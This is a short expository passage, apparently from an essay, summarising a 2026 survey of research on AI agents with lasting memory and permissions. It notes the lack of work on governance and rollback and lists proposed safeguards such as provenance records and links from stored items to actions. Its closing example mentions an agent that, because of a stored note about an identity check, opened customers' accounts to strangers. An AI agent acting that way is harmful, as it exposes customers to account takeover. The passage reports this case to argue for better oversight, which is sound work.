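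Researchers have paid little attention to this part of the problem. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory, permissions and commitments. They found far more on how agents accumulate and retrieve these than on how anyone governs them, recovers from errors in them or gives them up, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They say their collection maps the field but is not complete. They think such systems should preserve, among other properties, a record of each item's source, limits on where it applies, deletion that reaches every copy, and a link from each stored item to the actions it led to. The telephone company could delete the note about the identity check in a minute, but without that last link it would have no quick way to find the customers whose accounts the agent had opened to strangers.
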